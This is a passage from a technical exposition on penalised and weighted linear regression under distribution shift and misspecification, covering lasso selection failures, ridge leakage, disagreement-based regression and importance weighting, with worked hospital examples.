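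$$0.475\,(1,1) + 0.25\,(1,-1) = (0.725,\ 0.225) .$$

So ridge shrinks the difference between $S$ and $V$ most, because this difference varies least in training. If the correlation changes to $-0.9$, it becomes the direction with most of the variation. For a correlation $\rho$ in the new environment, the excess error is

$$0.275^2 + 0.225^2 - 2\times 0.275\times 0.225\,\rho ,$$

which rises from 0.015 at $\rho = 0.9$ to 0.238 at $\rho = -0.9$. A ridge model with the same penalty but without $V$ would have a coefficient of 0.909 on $S$ and an excess error of 0.008 in both environments.

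The lasso does not make this transfer here. At a threshold of 0.1, it gives $S$ a weight of 0.9 and $V$ a weight of exactly zero, so the excess error is 0.01 whatever the correlation in the new environment.

### When the lasso selects the wrong variables

The lasso adds a variable only if its covariance with the current residual exceeds the threshold $t$. In the example with one $S$, the coefficient on $S$ is $1-t$, so shrinkage leaves $tS$ in the residual. The covariance of $V$ with this residual is $0.9\,t$, which is always below $t$, so the lasso does not add $V$.

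With two stable variables, the remainders can add up. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let

$$Y = S_1 + S_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad V = 0.6\,S_1 + 0.6\,S_2 + \text{independent noise},$$

with enough noise to give $V$ variance 1 as well. If the lasso left $V$ out, the residual would contain $tS_1 + tS_2$, whose covariance with $V$ is $0.6\,t + 0.6\,t = 1.2\,t$. This is above the threshold, so $V$ has to enter at every penalty for which $S_1$ and $S_2$ are in the model.

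Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, turn this argument into a general criterion, the irrepresentable condition. Let $C_{SS}$ be the covariance matrix of the variables with nonzero true coefficients $\beta_S$, and let $C_{VS}$ contain the covariances of the other variables with them. The condition is

$$\left|\,C_{VS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\,\right| < 1$$

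for each of the other variables. The product $C_{VS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients from a regression of $V$ on $S$. To check the condition, one adds up these coefficients after reversing the sign of those whose stable variable has a negative effect on the outcome. In the example the sum is 1.2, so the condition fails.

For a correct linear model with a fixed number of variables, Zhao and Yu prove that under this condition the lasso finds the right variables, with the right signs, with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, provided the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate. If the sum exceeds 1, no penalty achieves this, even one chosen separately for each sample. Zhao and Yu explain that the lasso shrinks the true coefficients too heavily, and the irrelevant variable compensates for some of the loss.

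Whether the lasso selects the right model depends on the signs of the effects as well as the correlations. If $S_2$ had an effect of $-1$, the sum would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 observations, in which the irrelevant variable had a coefficient of 2/3 on each of the two relevant variables. When the true effects were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. When they were $-2$ and 3, the lasso could select the right model.

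With a single true variable, the condition holds for every correlation below 1, but it can fail when there are more. When Zhao and Yu drew covariance matrices at random, the condition held for 22% of them with 8 true variables among 32, and for 4% with 16 among 64.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, asks how many cases the lasso needs when a condition of this type does hold. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, of which $s$ out of $p$ have an effect, the answer is about

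$$n = 2s\log(p-s) + s + 1 .$$

The lasso needs only about 150 cases to find 10 true variables among 1,000. If the condition fails, however, more cases don't help, because the condition depends on the correlations in the population, which don't change with sample size.

Selecting the wrong variable does limited damage as long as the linear model is correct. In the example with the sum of 1.2, a threshold of 0.1 gives $S_1$ and $S_2$ weights of 0.857 each and $V$ a weight of 0.071. The excess error is 0.021 in training and 0.070 if the relation between $V$ and the stable variables reverses. The weight on $V$ is proportional to the threshold when the threshold is small, so it shrinks toward zero if the analyst lowers the penalty as the sample grows. The lasso still selects $V$, but its predictions converge to the correct ones.

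### The lasso when the linear model is wrong

In the running example $V$ is uncorrelated with $S_1$ and $S_2$, so the sum in the irrepresentable condition is zero and the condition holds by the widest possible margin. The lasso still admits $V$ first. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the outcome is linear in the inputs. Zhao and Yu mention selecting variables without their condition by fitting least squares and discarding small coefficients. This method also assumes linearity, and here it would discard $S_2$ before $V$.

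Without a correct model, there are no "right variables" in the sense of these theorems, and the theory guarantees less. Under conditions on the correlations, oracle inequalities show that the lasso predicts nearly as well as the best linear model with few variables. These inequalities measure error under the training distribution, where $V$ improves prediction. The excess errors of all the small models in the running example, fitted by least squares, show how much it helps.

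| Variables in the model | Excess error in training | Excess error under the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.70 | 3.26 |
| $S_1$ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| $S_2$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $S_1$, $V$ | 0.45 | 3.01 |
| $S_2$, $V$ | 0.61 | 3.17 |
| $S_1$, $S_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two variables that affect recovery give the highest training error of any pair, although they give by far the lowest error under the opposite rule. A method that finds the best sparse approximation for the training hospital will therefore include $V$, and will do so more reliably with more data.

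### Variants for correlated inputs

Statisticians have modified the lasso to deal with correlated inputs. In *Independently Interpretable Lasso*, Takada, Suzuki and Fujisawa (2017) distinguish methods that select correlated inputs together from methods designed to keep only one of them.

The elastic net, by Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie, belongs to the methods that select variables together. It adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty:

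$$\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2 .$$

The elastic net gives identical columns equal coefficients. This is reasonable if both columns measure the same underlying cause, but harmful if one is an unstable copy of the other. In the correct model with $\rho = 0.9$, where the plain lasso leaves $V$ out, an elastic net with $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ gives $V$ a nonzero coefficient at every lasso threshold below 0.45.

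The Uncorrelated Lasso aims for the opposite result. With $r_{jk}$ as the correlation between two inputs, its penalty is

$$\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j| + \lambda_2\sum_{j,k} r_{jk}^2\,\beta_j\beta_k .$$

Takada and colleagues point out that when two inputs are negatively correlated, the penalty encourages the duplication it was meant to prevent. The product $\beta_j\beta_k$ is negative when the coefficients have opposite signs, which lowers the penalty. For negatively correlated inputs, opposite signs mean that both inputs push the prediction in the same direction.

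Their own method, the Independently Interpretable Lasso, uses absolute values instead. In their scaling, where the squared error has a factor of one half, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\sum_j|\beta_j| + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{|r_{jk}|}{1-|r_{jk}|}\,|\beta_j||\beta_k|\right).$$

The penalty for using two inputs together grows without limit as their correlation approaches 1. This penalty can fix the failing case above. Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ are in the model with weights of 0.9 each, at a threshold of $t = 0.1$. The correlation of $V$ with each of them is 0.6, so the factor for each pair is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. $V$ now enters only if its residual covariance is above $t\,(1 + 2.7\,\alpha)$ instead of $t$. Its covariance is $1.2\,t$, so any $\alpha$ above 0.074 keeps it out.

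Takada and colleagues simulated 50 cases with 100 inputs, arranged in ten groups of ten. Each group had one true variable, and inputs within a group had correlations of 0.95. Their method had a mean squared prediction error of 1.45 and selected 13.5 variables on average, while the lasso had an error of 2.67 and selected 34.1. The test cases came from the same distribution as the training cases, and the linear model was correct. Their theory also assumes a correct linear model, and in their theory the method's advantage over the lasso is clearest when the true variables are uncorrelated with one another.

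Shen and colleagues object that both kinds of method depend on a correct guess about the groups of correlated variables. Selecting a whole group includes any irrelevant variables in it, while keeping only one variable loses information if the group contains several true ones. Under misspecification, the method may also keep the wrong variable. Suppose recovery $Y$ depends only on whether a standard Gaussian severity score $S$ is above or below zero, so $Y$ is the sign of $S$ plus noise. A flag $V$ agrees with that sign in 95% of training cases. Its covariance with $Y$ is 0.9, while the covariance of $S$ with $Y$ is only 0.80, because a straight line fits a step badly. If the penalty for using both is high enough, the best fit keeps the flag and drops the score.

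None of the variants helps in the running example, where all pairwise correlations are zero. The additional term of the Independently Interpretable Lasso therefore vanishes, which leaves the ordinary lasso, and the Uncorrelated Lasso reduces to the elastic net. The elastic net subtracts $\lambda_1/2$ from each coefficient and divides the result by $1+\lambda_2$, which keeps the coefficients in the order $V$, $S_1$, $S_2$.

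### When a penalty helps under shift

Most of the calculations so far have assumed unlimited data, so they leave out the main benefit of penalties, which is to reduce sampling error. In a small sample, this reduction can outweigh the harm from weight leaking to $V$, even after the correlation has reversed.

We return to the correct model $Y = S + \varepsilon$ with $\rho = 0.9$ and a noise variance of 1. The table gives the expected excess error, including sampling error, for training samples whose inputs have exactly these variances and this correlation. For simplicity, the model has no intercept.

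| Training cases | Method | Excess error at correlation 0.9 | Excess error at correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Least squares | 0.100 | 0.953 |
| 20 | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.073 | 0.478 |
| 1,000 | Least squares | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.016 | 0.242 |
| 1,000 | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.002$ | 0.002 | 0.019 |

With 20 cases, least squares can barely separate the effects of $S$ and $V$, and its errors in the difference between them add a lot to its prediction error when the correlation reverses. Ridge halves this added error. With 1,000 cases, ridge with the same penalty adds more than ten times as much error as least squares. Leakage in a correct model therefore comes from a penalty that is too large for the sample. A penalty of $2/n$ is best for this example at every sample size, and at 1,000 cases it has almost no effect.

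The best penalty is $2/n$ for both columns of the table. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for the case where the covariance matrix of the inputs changes but the coefficients stay the same. If the true coefficients are random, with no preferred direction, the best penalty on average is the ratio of inputs to cases divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the new covariance matrix. A penalty tuned on training data is then also right for the new environment. They caution that coefficients without a preferred direction are unrealistic.

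For fixed coefficients, the best penalty generally depends on the new environment, and it can be negative, which rewards large coefficients. A negative penalty can make sense when there are more inputs than cases, because ridge then shrinks coefficients even at $\lambda = 0$, and the negative penalty cancels part of that shrinkage. Patil and colleagues show that with fewer inputs than cases, a change in the covariance matrix alone never makes a negative penalty optimal in large problems.

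A change in the coefficients can do so, and this part of Patil and colleagues' theory is relevant to misspecified models. They don't assume that the linear model is correct, and their coefficients are the population coefficients of least squares. At the hospital with the opposite rule, the coefficient on $V$ is $-0.8$ instead of $0.8$, while the covariance matrix of the inputs is unchanged. They call this a "regression shift", although the expected outcome given all three inputs is the same at both hospitals.

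With unlimited training data, one can calculate the best ridge penalty for each new hospital in the running example.

| Agreement at the new hospital | Best ridge penalty | Excess error with that penalty | Excess error with no penalty | Least squares without $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 90% (training) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 1 |
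| 10% | unlimited | 1.34 | 2.92 | 1 |

The best ridge penalty is negative if the new hospital follows the assignment rule more strictly than the training hospital, because the therapist column should then have more weight than it does, and positive if the new hospital follows the rule less strictly. But ridge can't shrink the weight on $V$ without also shrinking the correct weights on $S_1$ and $S_2$, so at 50% agreement even the best penalty is worse than leaving $V$ out.

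Patil and colleagues also found that the best penalty changed on real data, when they used ridge to predict handwritten digits from images. The best penalty was 1.03 when the test images included all digits. It fell to 0.48 when they removed the fours, to 0 when they also removed the threes, and to −0.48 when they then removed the twos. They calculated these values with knowledge of the test distribution, and they leave open how to choose the penalty from data when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

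Misspecification often has a different meaning in recent work that also considers distribution shift. In *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025), which covers covariate shift, it typically means that the true function is less smooth than the method assumes. A flexible method can approximate a rough function more and more closely as data accumulate, but a linear model without the product $S_1S_2$ can't do the same, whatever its penalty.

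## How a small model error grows under shift, and weighting by density ratios

The omitted term in the running example is larger than either of the correct coefficients, so leaving it out causes errors, as expected. Under shift, even an omitted term too small to notice in the training data can cause a large error in a new environment. This can happen because the inputs are strongly correlated in training, or because the new environment consists mostly of cases that were rare in training.

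### Growth through correlated inputs

Shen and colleagues consider an outcome that is linear up to a small term $b(x)$:

$$Y = \beta_0 + x^\top\beta + b(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad |b(x)| \le \delta .$$

This is the omitted term under another name, except that it may depend on all the inputs and not only on $S$. Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction where they vary least. With unlimited data, the least-squares slopes $\hat\beta$ then satisfy

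$$\lVert\hat\beta - \beta\rVert \le \frac{\delta}{\gamma} .$$

By Cochran's formula, the error $\Delta = \hat\beta - \beta$ consists of the slopes from regressing $b(x)$ on the inputs. The fitted values of a regression never vary more than the variable it fits, so the variance of $x^\top\Delta$ is at most $\delta^2$. It is also at least $\gamma^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, because the inputs have a variance of at least $\gamma^2$ in every direction. Combining the two inequalities proves the result.

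For two standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$, the smallest eigenvalue is $1-|\rho|$. The factor $1/\gamma$ is 1 for uncorrelated inputs, 3.2 at a correlation of 0.9, and 10 at 0.99. With more inputs, it can be large even if every pairwise correlation is small. Ten standardised inputs with pairwise correlations of $-0.1$ have a smallest eigenvalue of $1 - 9\times 0.1 = 0.1$, so the factor is again 3.2.

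A least-squares fit can come very close to this limit. Let $S$ be a severity score with variance 1 and a symmetric distribution, and suppose that recovery follows a straight line except for a small deviation:

$$Y = S + 0.1\,c(S) + \varepsilon .$$

The function $c(S)$ is $+1$ for the half of patients whose scores are unusually high or low, and $-1$ for the other half. The second input $V$ is a nurse's copy of the score that happens to deviate in the same way, so $V$ equals $S + 0.1\,c(S)$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model that uses $S$ alone, with a slope of 1, is off by 0.1 for every patient, so its excess error is 0.01 everywhere.

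Least squares fits $0.01\,S + 0.99\,V$, which lowers the excess error in training to 0.0001. Its slopes are a distance of 1.40 from the correct values $(1, 0)$, and $\delta/\gamma$ is 1.41. At a hospital where $V$ has the same variance but is unrelated to $S$, this model's excess error is 1.98, nearly 200 times that of the model without $V$.

Strong correlation between the inputs (collinearity) is not the only cause of failure. In the running example, the inputs are uncorrelated, so $\gamma = 1$, and the omitted term has size $\delta = 1$. The slopes can therefore move by at most 1, and they move by 0.8. This error is large because the omitted term is large, not because anything magnifies it.

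Collinearity doesn't always lead to failure. If $S$ and $V$ are jointly Gaussian and the omitted term depends only on $S$, then $V$ gets no weight even at a correlation of 0.99, and the slope on a standardised $S$ moves by at most $\delta$. The factor $1/\gamma$ describes the worst omitted term of a given size, and an analyst cannot tell from the inputs alone whether the actual term is of that kind. Shen and colleagues cautiously try to reduce the correlations by reweighting the training cases, a method the next section examines.

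### Growth through rare cases

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study the same question for any class of predictors, linear or not. They assume that some predictor $\bar h$ in the class is within $\delta$ of the true function $f$ at every input. (They write $\varepsilon$ for this distance.) They also assume that the density ratio

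$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

never exceeds some number $C$, so no kind of case becomes more than $C$ times as common. With unlimited training data, the predictor $\hat h$ that ERM chooses then satisfies

$$E_{\text{test}}\big[(\hat h-f)^2\big] = E_{\text{train}}\big[w\,(\hat h-f)^2\big] \le C\,E_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat h-f)^2\big] \le C\,\delta^2 .$$

The equality rewrites an average over test cases as a weighted average over training cases. The next step replaces every weight with the largest one. The last step holds because ERM picks the predictor with the lowest training error, which cannot be higher than that of $\bar h$. With $n$ training cases, the bound has an extra term proportional to $C/n$, which vanishes as the sample grows, but the $C\delta^2$ term remains.

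This is disappointing, because $\bar h$ is in the class and has an excess error of at most $\delta^2$ in every environment. Amortila and colleagues show that ERM can still have an error close to $C\delta^2$, even when the class has just two predictors. Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1 in training, and let the outcome be the toss of a fair coin, so the correct prediction is 0.5 for every $x$. The test cases all come from the lowest hundredth of the interval, which makes $C = 100$.

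One predictor predicts 0.54 everywhere, so $\delta = 0.04$. The other predicts 0.5 everywhere except in the lowest hundredth, where it predicts 0.89. Its training error is $0.01\times 0.39^2 = 0.00152$, just below the constant predictor's $0.04^2 = 0.0016$, so ERM selects it. In the test environment its error is 0.152, while the constant predictor's is still 0.0016. As its prediction in the lowest hundredth approaches 0.9, its test error approaches $0.16 = C\delta^2$.

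A linear model is not a choice between two predictors, since it can also take any mixture of them. Amortila and colleagues calculate what happens when one fits the best mixture by least squares, as a method called the star algorithm does. In the limiting case, where the second predictor misses by 0.4, the best mixture is half of each. Its test error is

$$\tfrac14\big(\sqrt C+1\big)^2\delta^2 ,$$

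which is 30 times $\delta^2$ for $C = 100$. This is better than 100 times, but for large $C$ the error still grows in proportion to $C$.

In the running example, the linear model $0.5\,S_1 + 0.3\,S_2$ misses by exactly 1 for every patient, and no linear model in the three inputs has a smaller maximum miss, so $\delta = 1$. Least squares with $V$ misses by 0.2 for nine in ten training patients and by 1.8 for the rest. Patients with the larger miss are nine times as common at the hospital with 10% agreement, so $C = 9$ and the limit on the excess error is $C\delta^2 = 9$. Replacing $\delta^2$ with the training error of 0.36 tightens the limit to $9\times 0.36 = 3.24$. The actual excess error is 2.92.

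A larger density ratio does not make the error in this example much worse. If $V$ agreed with the product in 99% of training cases and in 1% at the new hospital, $C$ would be 99 but the excess error would be only 3.88. The weight on $V$ approaches 1 as the agreement in training rises, and because $V$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, a prediction can be off by at most 2. The worst case requires an input that takes extreme values in the rare cases, where a modest weight then produces a very large error.

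If $\bar h$ is close to the truth only on average over the training distribution, no method that selects a member of the class can prevent the error from growing under shift, because the class might contain only the second predictor in the coin example.

An analyst who chooses which inputs to collect can sometimes prevent the problem. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) gives an error bound that depends on how closely the chosen inputs match the test distribution and whether they amplify or counteract the model's error. For example, if a hospital assigned its training patients to Anna and Ben by coin toss, agreement would be 50%, least squares would give $V$ no weight, and the excess error would be 1 at every hospital.

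### Disagreement-based regression

In the coin example, the second predictor has the lower average squared error because it is slightly more accurate on 99% of the cases. Minimising the largest error instead is not a reliable fix, because it can select the wrong prediction when the outcome is noisy. Suppose an outcome is 1 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. The correct prediction of 0.25 is off by up to 0.75, whereas a prediction of 0.5 is always off by 0.5, so minimising the largest error selects 0.5.

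Amortila and colleagues propose to ignore the small savings. Their method, disagreement-based regression, compares predictors in pairs, and only on cases where the two differ by at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_h\ \max_{h'}\ \frac1n\sum_{i:\,|h(x_i)-h'(x_i)|\ge\tau}\Big[(h(x_i)-y_i)^2-(h'(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big] .$$

For each candidate $h$, the analyst finds the other candidate $h'$ that improves on it most on the cases where the two disagree, and then selects the candidate for which this largest improvement is smallest. In the coin example, with a threshold of 0.12, the two predictors disagree only in the lowest hundredth. The constant predictor is far better there, so the method selects it.

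The proof that this works in general has three steps.

1. Suppose that $h$ and $\bar h$ differ by at least $2\delta$ at some input. Since $\bar h$ is within $\delta$ of the truth, $h$ must be at least $\delta$ away from it. So $h$ is never closer to the truth than $\bar h$ on the cases that count, and with unlimited data no rival defeats $\bar h$.
2. With a threshold of at least $3\delta$, the sums over the training cases approach their population values quickly, with an error of order $1/n$, for every $h$ in the class at once.
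3. The selected predictor suffers no worse a defeat than $\bar h$ does, so $\bar h$ beats it by at most an amount of order $1/n$. It can therefore differ from $\bar h$ by more than the threshold only in a share of the training cases that shrinks as $n$ grows. Everywhere else it is within $3\delta + \delta = 4\delta$ of the truth.

Squaring $4\delta$ gives $16\delta^2$, and the remaining cases add $\delta^2$ and a term that falls like $C/n$. With enough data, the excess error is therefore at most about $17\delta^2$ in any test environment, however large $C$ is, and the method requires no information about that environment. For small shifts, where $C$ is below 17, ERM's limit of $C\delta^2$ is lower. A threshold of $2\delta$ reduces the constant from 17 to 10, but the sample-size term then falls only like $1/\sqrt n$.

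To see how much protection to expect in the running example, we can apply the theorem's criterion to all linear models with unlimited data, although the theorem itself covers only finite classes. With $\delta = 1$, the threshold is 3. A rival that differs from a model by 3 or more can be closer to the truth only where the model's error exceeds 1.5. A model with the correct coefficients on $S_1$ and $S_2$ and a positive weight $v$ on $V$ has an error of at most $1+v$, so no rival defeats it if $v$ is at most 0.5.

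For larger weights, some other linear model differs from this one by 3 at just one combination of inputs and is more accurate there. The method therefore rejects the least-squares weight of 0.8 but accepts every weight between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. At the hospital with 10% agreement, the accepted weights give excess errors between 0.45 and 2.05, compared with 2.92 for least squares.

The theorem is hard to apply in practice. It requires a finite class and assumes that outcomes and predictions lie between $-1$ and 1. The search runs over all pairs of predictors, and the cases included in the sum change abruptly as the predictors change. Amortila and colleagues do not expect this search to be feasible as it stands.

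The threshold also depends on $\delta$, which an analyst rarely knows. They suggest trying a doubling series of thresholds and taking the smallest one for which some predictor does nearly as well as possible at that threshold and all larger ones. This gives essentially the same guarantee without requiring $\delta$. They leave to future work how often the growth in error causes serious trouble in practice.

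Their main application is reinforcement learning, where a system learns from data collected under one decision rule and then has to evaluate others. These other rules lead to different situations, so the test distribution depends on choices the system has not made yet.

### Weighting for a known test distribution

An analyst who does know the test inputs can aim directly at that distribution. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira multiplies the loss of each training case by its density ratio. For a linear model with squared loss this is weighted least squares:

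$$\hat\beta_w = \arg\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\big(y_i-\beta_0-x_i^\top\beta\big)^2 .$$

The method, called importance weighting, works because multiplying by $w(x)$ replaces the training density with the test density in every average. Under covariate shift, the weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and Kimura and Hino write out the calculation for a general loss. With unlimited data, weighted least squares reaches the population coefficients of the test environment without any outcomes from that environment.

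At the hospital with 10% agreement, a patient for whom $V$ disagrees with $S_1S_2$ is nine times as common as in training, and one for whom they agree is one ninth as common. The weights are therefore 9 and 1/9, and the weighted coefficient on $V$ is

$$E_{\text{train}}[w\,V\,S_1S_2] = 0.9\times\tfrac19 - 0.1\times 9 = -0.8 .$$

The coefficients on $S_1$ and $S_2$ do not change. The excess error at the new hospital falls from 2.92 to 0.36, well below the 1.00 of the model without $V$. But the weighted model is no more stable than the original. It fits the new hospital instead of the training hospital, where its excess error would be 2.92.

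If the linear model were correct, the coefficients would be the same for both hospitals and the weights would only add noise. How much noise depends on how uneven they are. A weighted mean of independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while an ordinary mean of $m$ errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

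$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{E_{\text{train}}[w^2]} ,$$

where the approximation holds for large samples and weights that average 1, as density ratios do. Shen and colleagues derive the same dependence for regression coefficients, whose sampling error grows with the square root of $E[w^2]$.

In the running example, $E[w^2] = 0.1\times 81 + 0.9/81 = 8.1$, so the effective sample size is $n/8.1$, or 123 for 1,000 training patients. About 100 of these patients have a weight of 9, and together they have 90% of the total weight. Weighting raises the standard error on the coefficient of $V$ from 0.037 to 0.092, but it is still clearly worthwhile here. In large samples, sampling error in the four coefficients, including the intercept, adds about $34/n$ to the excess error, or 0.03 for 1,000 patients.

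The noise added by weighting rises steeply with the number of inputs that shift. If the mean of a standard normal input moves by $m$ standard deviations, $E[w^2] = e^{m^2}$, which is 2.7 for a move of one and 55 for a move of two. If ten independent inputs each move by one, $E[w^2]$ is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The same shift only doubles Ge and colleagues' bound on the excess error of a correct model fitted without weights. Weighting a nearly correct model with many inputs may therefore add far more error through noise than the model's misspecification would have caused.

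Weights can also repair cross-validation, which failed to detect the problem with $V$. Kimura and Hino describe a version that multiplies each held-out error by the density ratio. In the running example, its estimate of the excess error for the model with $V$ is

$$0.1\times 9\times 3.24 + 0.9\times\tfrac19\times 0.04 = 2.92 ,$$

which is the correct value for the new hospital. The model without $V$ scores 1.00, so an analyst choosing between the two unweighted models would now drop $V$. Such estimates deserve some caution, because Kimura and Hino also report experiments in which several versions of importance weighting consistently underestimated the test error.

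### Flattened and truncated weights

Less extreme weights reduce the noise but leave some of the bias. Shimodaira's own proposal was to raise the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives ordinary least squares, and a power of 1 gives full importance weighting. Kimura and Hino compare this with relative weights, which divide the test density by a mixture of the two densities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{test}}(x)} .$$

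A relative weight can never exceed $1/\alpha$. A third option is truncation, which replaces every weight above some limit $D$ by $D$.

The table applies these weights to the running example, with unlimited data and a new hospital where the agreement is 10%.

| Weights | When $V$ disagrees | When $V$ agrees | Coefficient on $V$ | Excess error at the new hospital | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
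| None | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.92 | $n$ |
| Square root of the ratio | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | $n/2.8$ |
| Truncated at 3 | 3 | 0.11 | −0.50 | 0.45 | $n/5.7$ |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5 | 0.12 | −0.64 | 0.39 | $n/6.8$ |
| Full density ratio | 9 | 0.11 | −0.80 | 0.36 | $n/8.1$ |

Truncating the weights at 3 removes 96% of the error that full weighting would remove, with an effective sample about 40% larger. Taking the square root of the weights gives $V$ a coefficient of exactly zero here, because the weighted sample is then halfway between two hospitals with opposite rules. For another pair of hospitals, the coefficient would generally not be zero.

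The best truncation limit depends on the sample size $n$, because the noise shrinks with more data and the bias does not. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* therefore raises the limit as a small power of $n$. The paper studies flexible methods such as kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves instead of a fixed set of terms. It assumes that the density ratio is known.

The error of such a method can fall at a rate that depends on a smoothness parameter $r$, which is below one half in the misspecified case, and a parameter $\beta$ describing how restrictive the kernel is. The best possible rate for the root mean squared error is $n^{-r/(2r+1/\beta)}$. With $\beta = 2$, this rate is $n^{-0.40}$ for a smooth function with $r = 1$ and $n^{-0.31}$ for a rougher one with $r = 0.4$. If the density ratio is unbounded, truncated weights come arbitrarily close to the best rate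 for the smooth function, but the proven rate for the rougher one is only about $n^{-0.27}$. It is not known whether a better proof could close this gap.

These results are little guide to how much weighting helps a linear model without the product, where the weights only determine which wrong model is fitted. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* also notes that the benefit of weighting is less clear for flexible models, citing experiments in which its effect on neural networks faded during training.

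### Estimating the weights

Sometimes the analyst knows the selection rule and can compute the weights from it. In the earlier example, Anna and Ben each file nine in ten of the cases that interest them and one in ten of the others, so half of all cases are filed. The weight of a filed case is 0.5 divided by its chance of being filed, which is 0.56 for the cases that interest them and 5 for the others. Weighted least squares then gives the therapist a coefficient of zero, but the effective sample size falls to $n/2.8$.

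Usually the analyst has to estimate the density ratio from a sample of test inputs. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing works badly, because small errors in the denominator become large errors in the ratio. A method called least-squares importance fitting estimates the ratio directly, by looking for the function $\hat w$ with the smallest mean squared distance from the true $w$. This is possible without knowing $w$, because

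$$\tfrac12 E_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat w-w)^2\big] = \tfrac12E_{\text{train}}\big[\hat w^2\big]-E_{\text{test}}\big[\hat w\big]+\text{constant},$$

and the two averages on the right can be computed from the training and test inputs.

The running example is hard for any such method that uses only simple functions of the inputs. The means, correlations and two-way tables are identical at both hospitals, so weights that only match these quantities would all equal 1 and correct nothing. Finding the true weights requires the three-way product $S_1S_2V$. An analyst who thought to use that product could probably have included $S_1S_2$ in the outcome model, and would then need no weights.

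Even a suitable method may estimate the ratio poorly. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites earlier work in which the correction had high variance and depended heavily on the estimation method, even for shifts that looked minor. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. But the ratio is unbounded even when the input is normal and only its mean shifts.

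Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, reduce the dependence on the ratio by adding a flexible estimate $\hat f$ of the expected outcome. With $n$ training cases and $m$ test inputs $\tilde x_j$, they choose the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2-(\hat f(x_i)-x_i^\top\beta)^2\Big]+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\hat f(\tilde x_j)-\tilde x_j^\top\beta\big)^2 .$$

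The last sum fits the linear model to predicted outcomes for the test cases. The first sum uses the weighted training cases to correct for errors in those predictions. If $\hat f$ is right, the correction averages to a constant that does not depend on $\beta$, even with wrong weights. If the weights are right, the two terms containing $\hat f$ cancel on average, even if $\hat f$ is wrong. Statisticians therefore call the method doubly robust. Kato and colleagues estimate $\hat w$ and $\hat f$ on one half of the data, apply them to the other half, then swap the halves.

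In the running example, averaging the outcome within each of the eight combinations of inputs would give a correct $\hat f$, and the method would then recover the coefficient of $-0.8$ even if all the weights were 1. But if $\hat f$ is the ordinary linear fit and the weights are also 1, the coefficient stays at 0.8. The method works only if $\hat f$ or the weights are right, and getting either right requires the analyst to consider more than two inputs at a time.

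Kato and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 training cases and 500 test cases. The true function contained the squares and the product of two normally distributed inputs, whose means differed between training and test. The table shows the mean squared errors for independent inputs, which include the noise variance of 1.

| Method | Linear model without squares and product | Correct model |
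|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 7.30 | 1.01 |
| Weighted least squares, estimated ratio | 3.82 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust | 3.09 | 1.08 |

Weighting removed more than half of the misspecified model's excess error, and the doubly robust method removed somewhat more. For the correct model, both methods did slightly worse than ordinary least squares. In a second simulation, where a straight line approximated an S-shaped probability curve, the errors of the misspecified models were 0.194, 0.195 and 0.189, so there was almost nothing to gain.

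Kernel ridge regression without weights had an error of 1.03 in the first simulation, far below the errors of every version of the wrong linear model. Kato and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to the flexible estimate inside it, and recommend the method when the final model must be simple. For analysts who cannot fit a flexible model, they offer a version that uses the linear fit as $\hat f$, but this version works only if the estimated density ratio converges to the true one.

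## Weights that remove correlation, and how they performed

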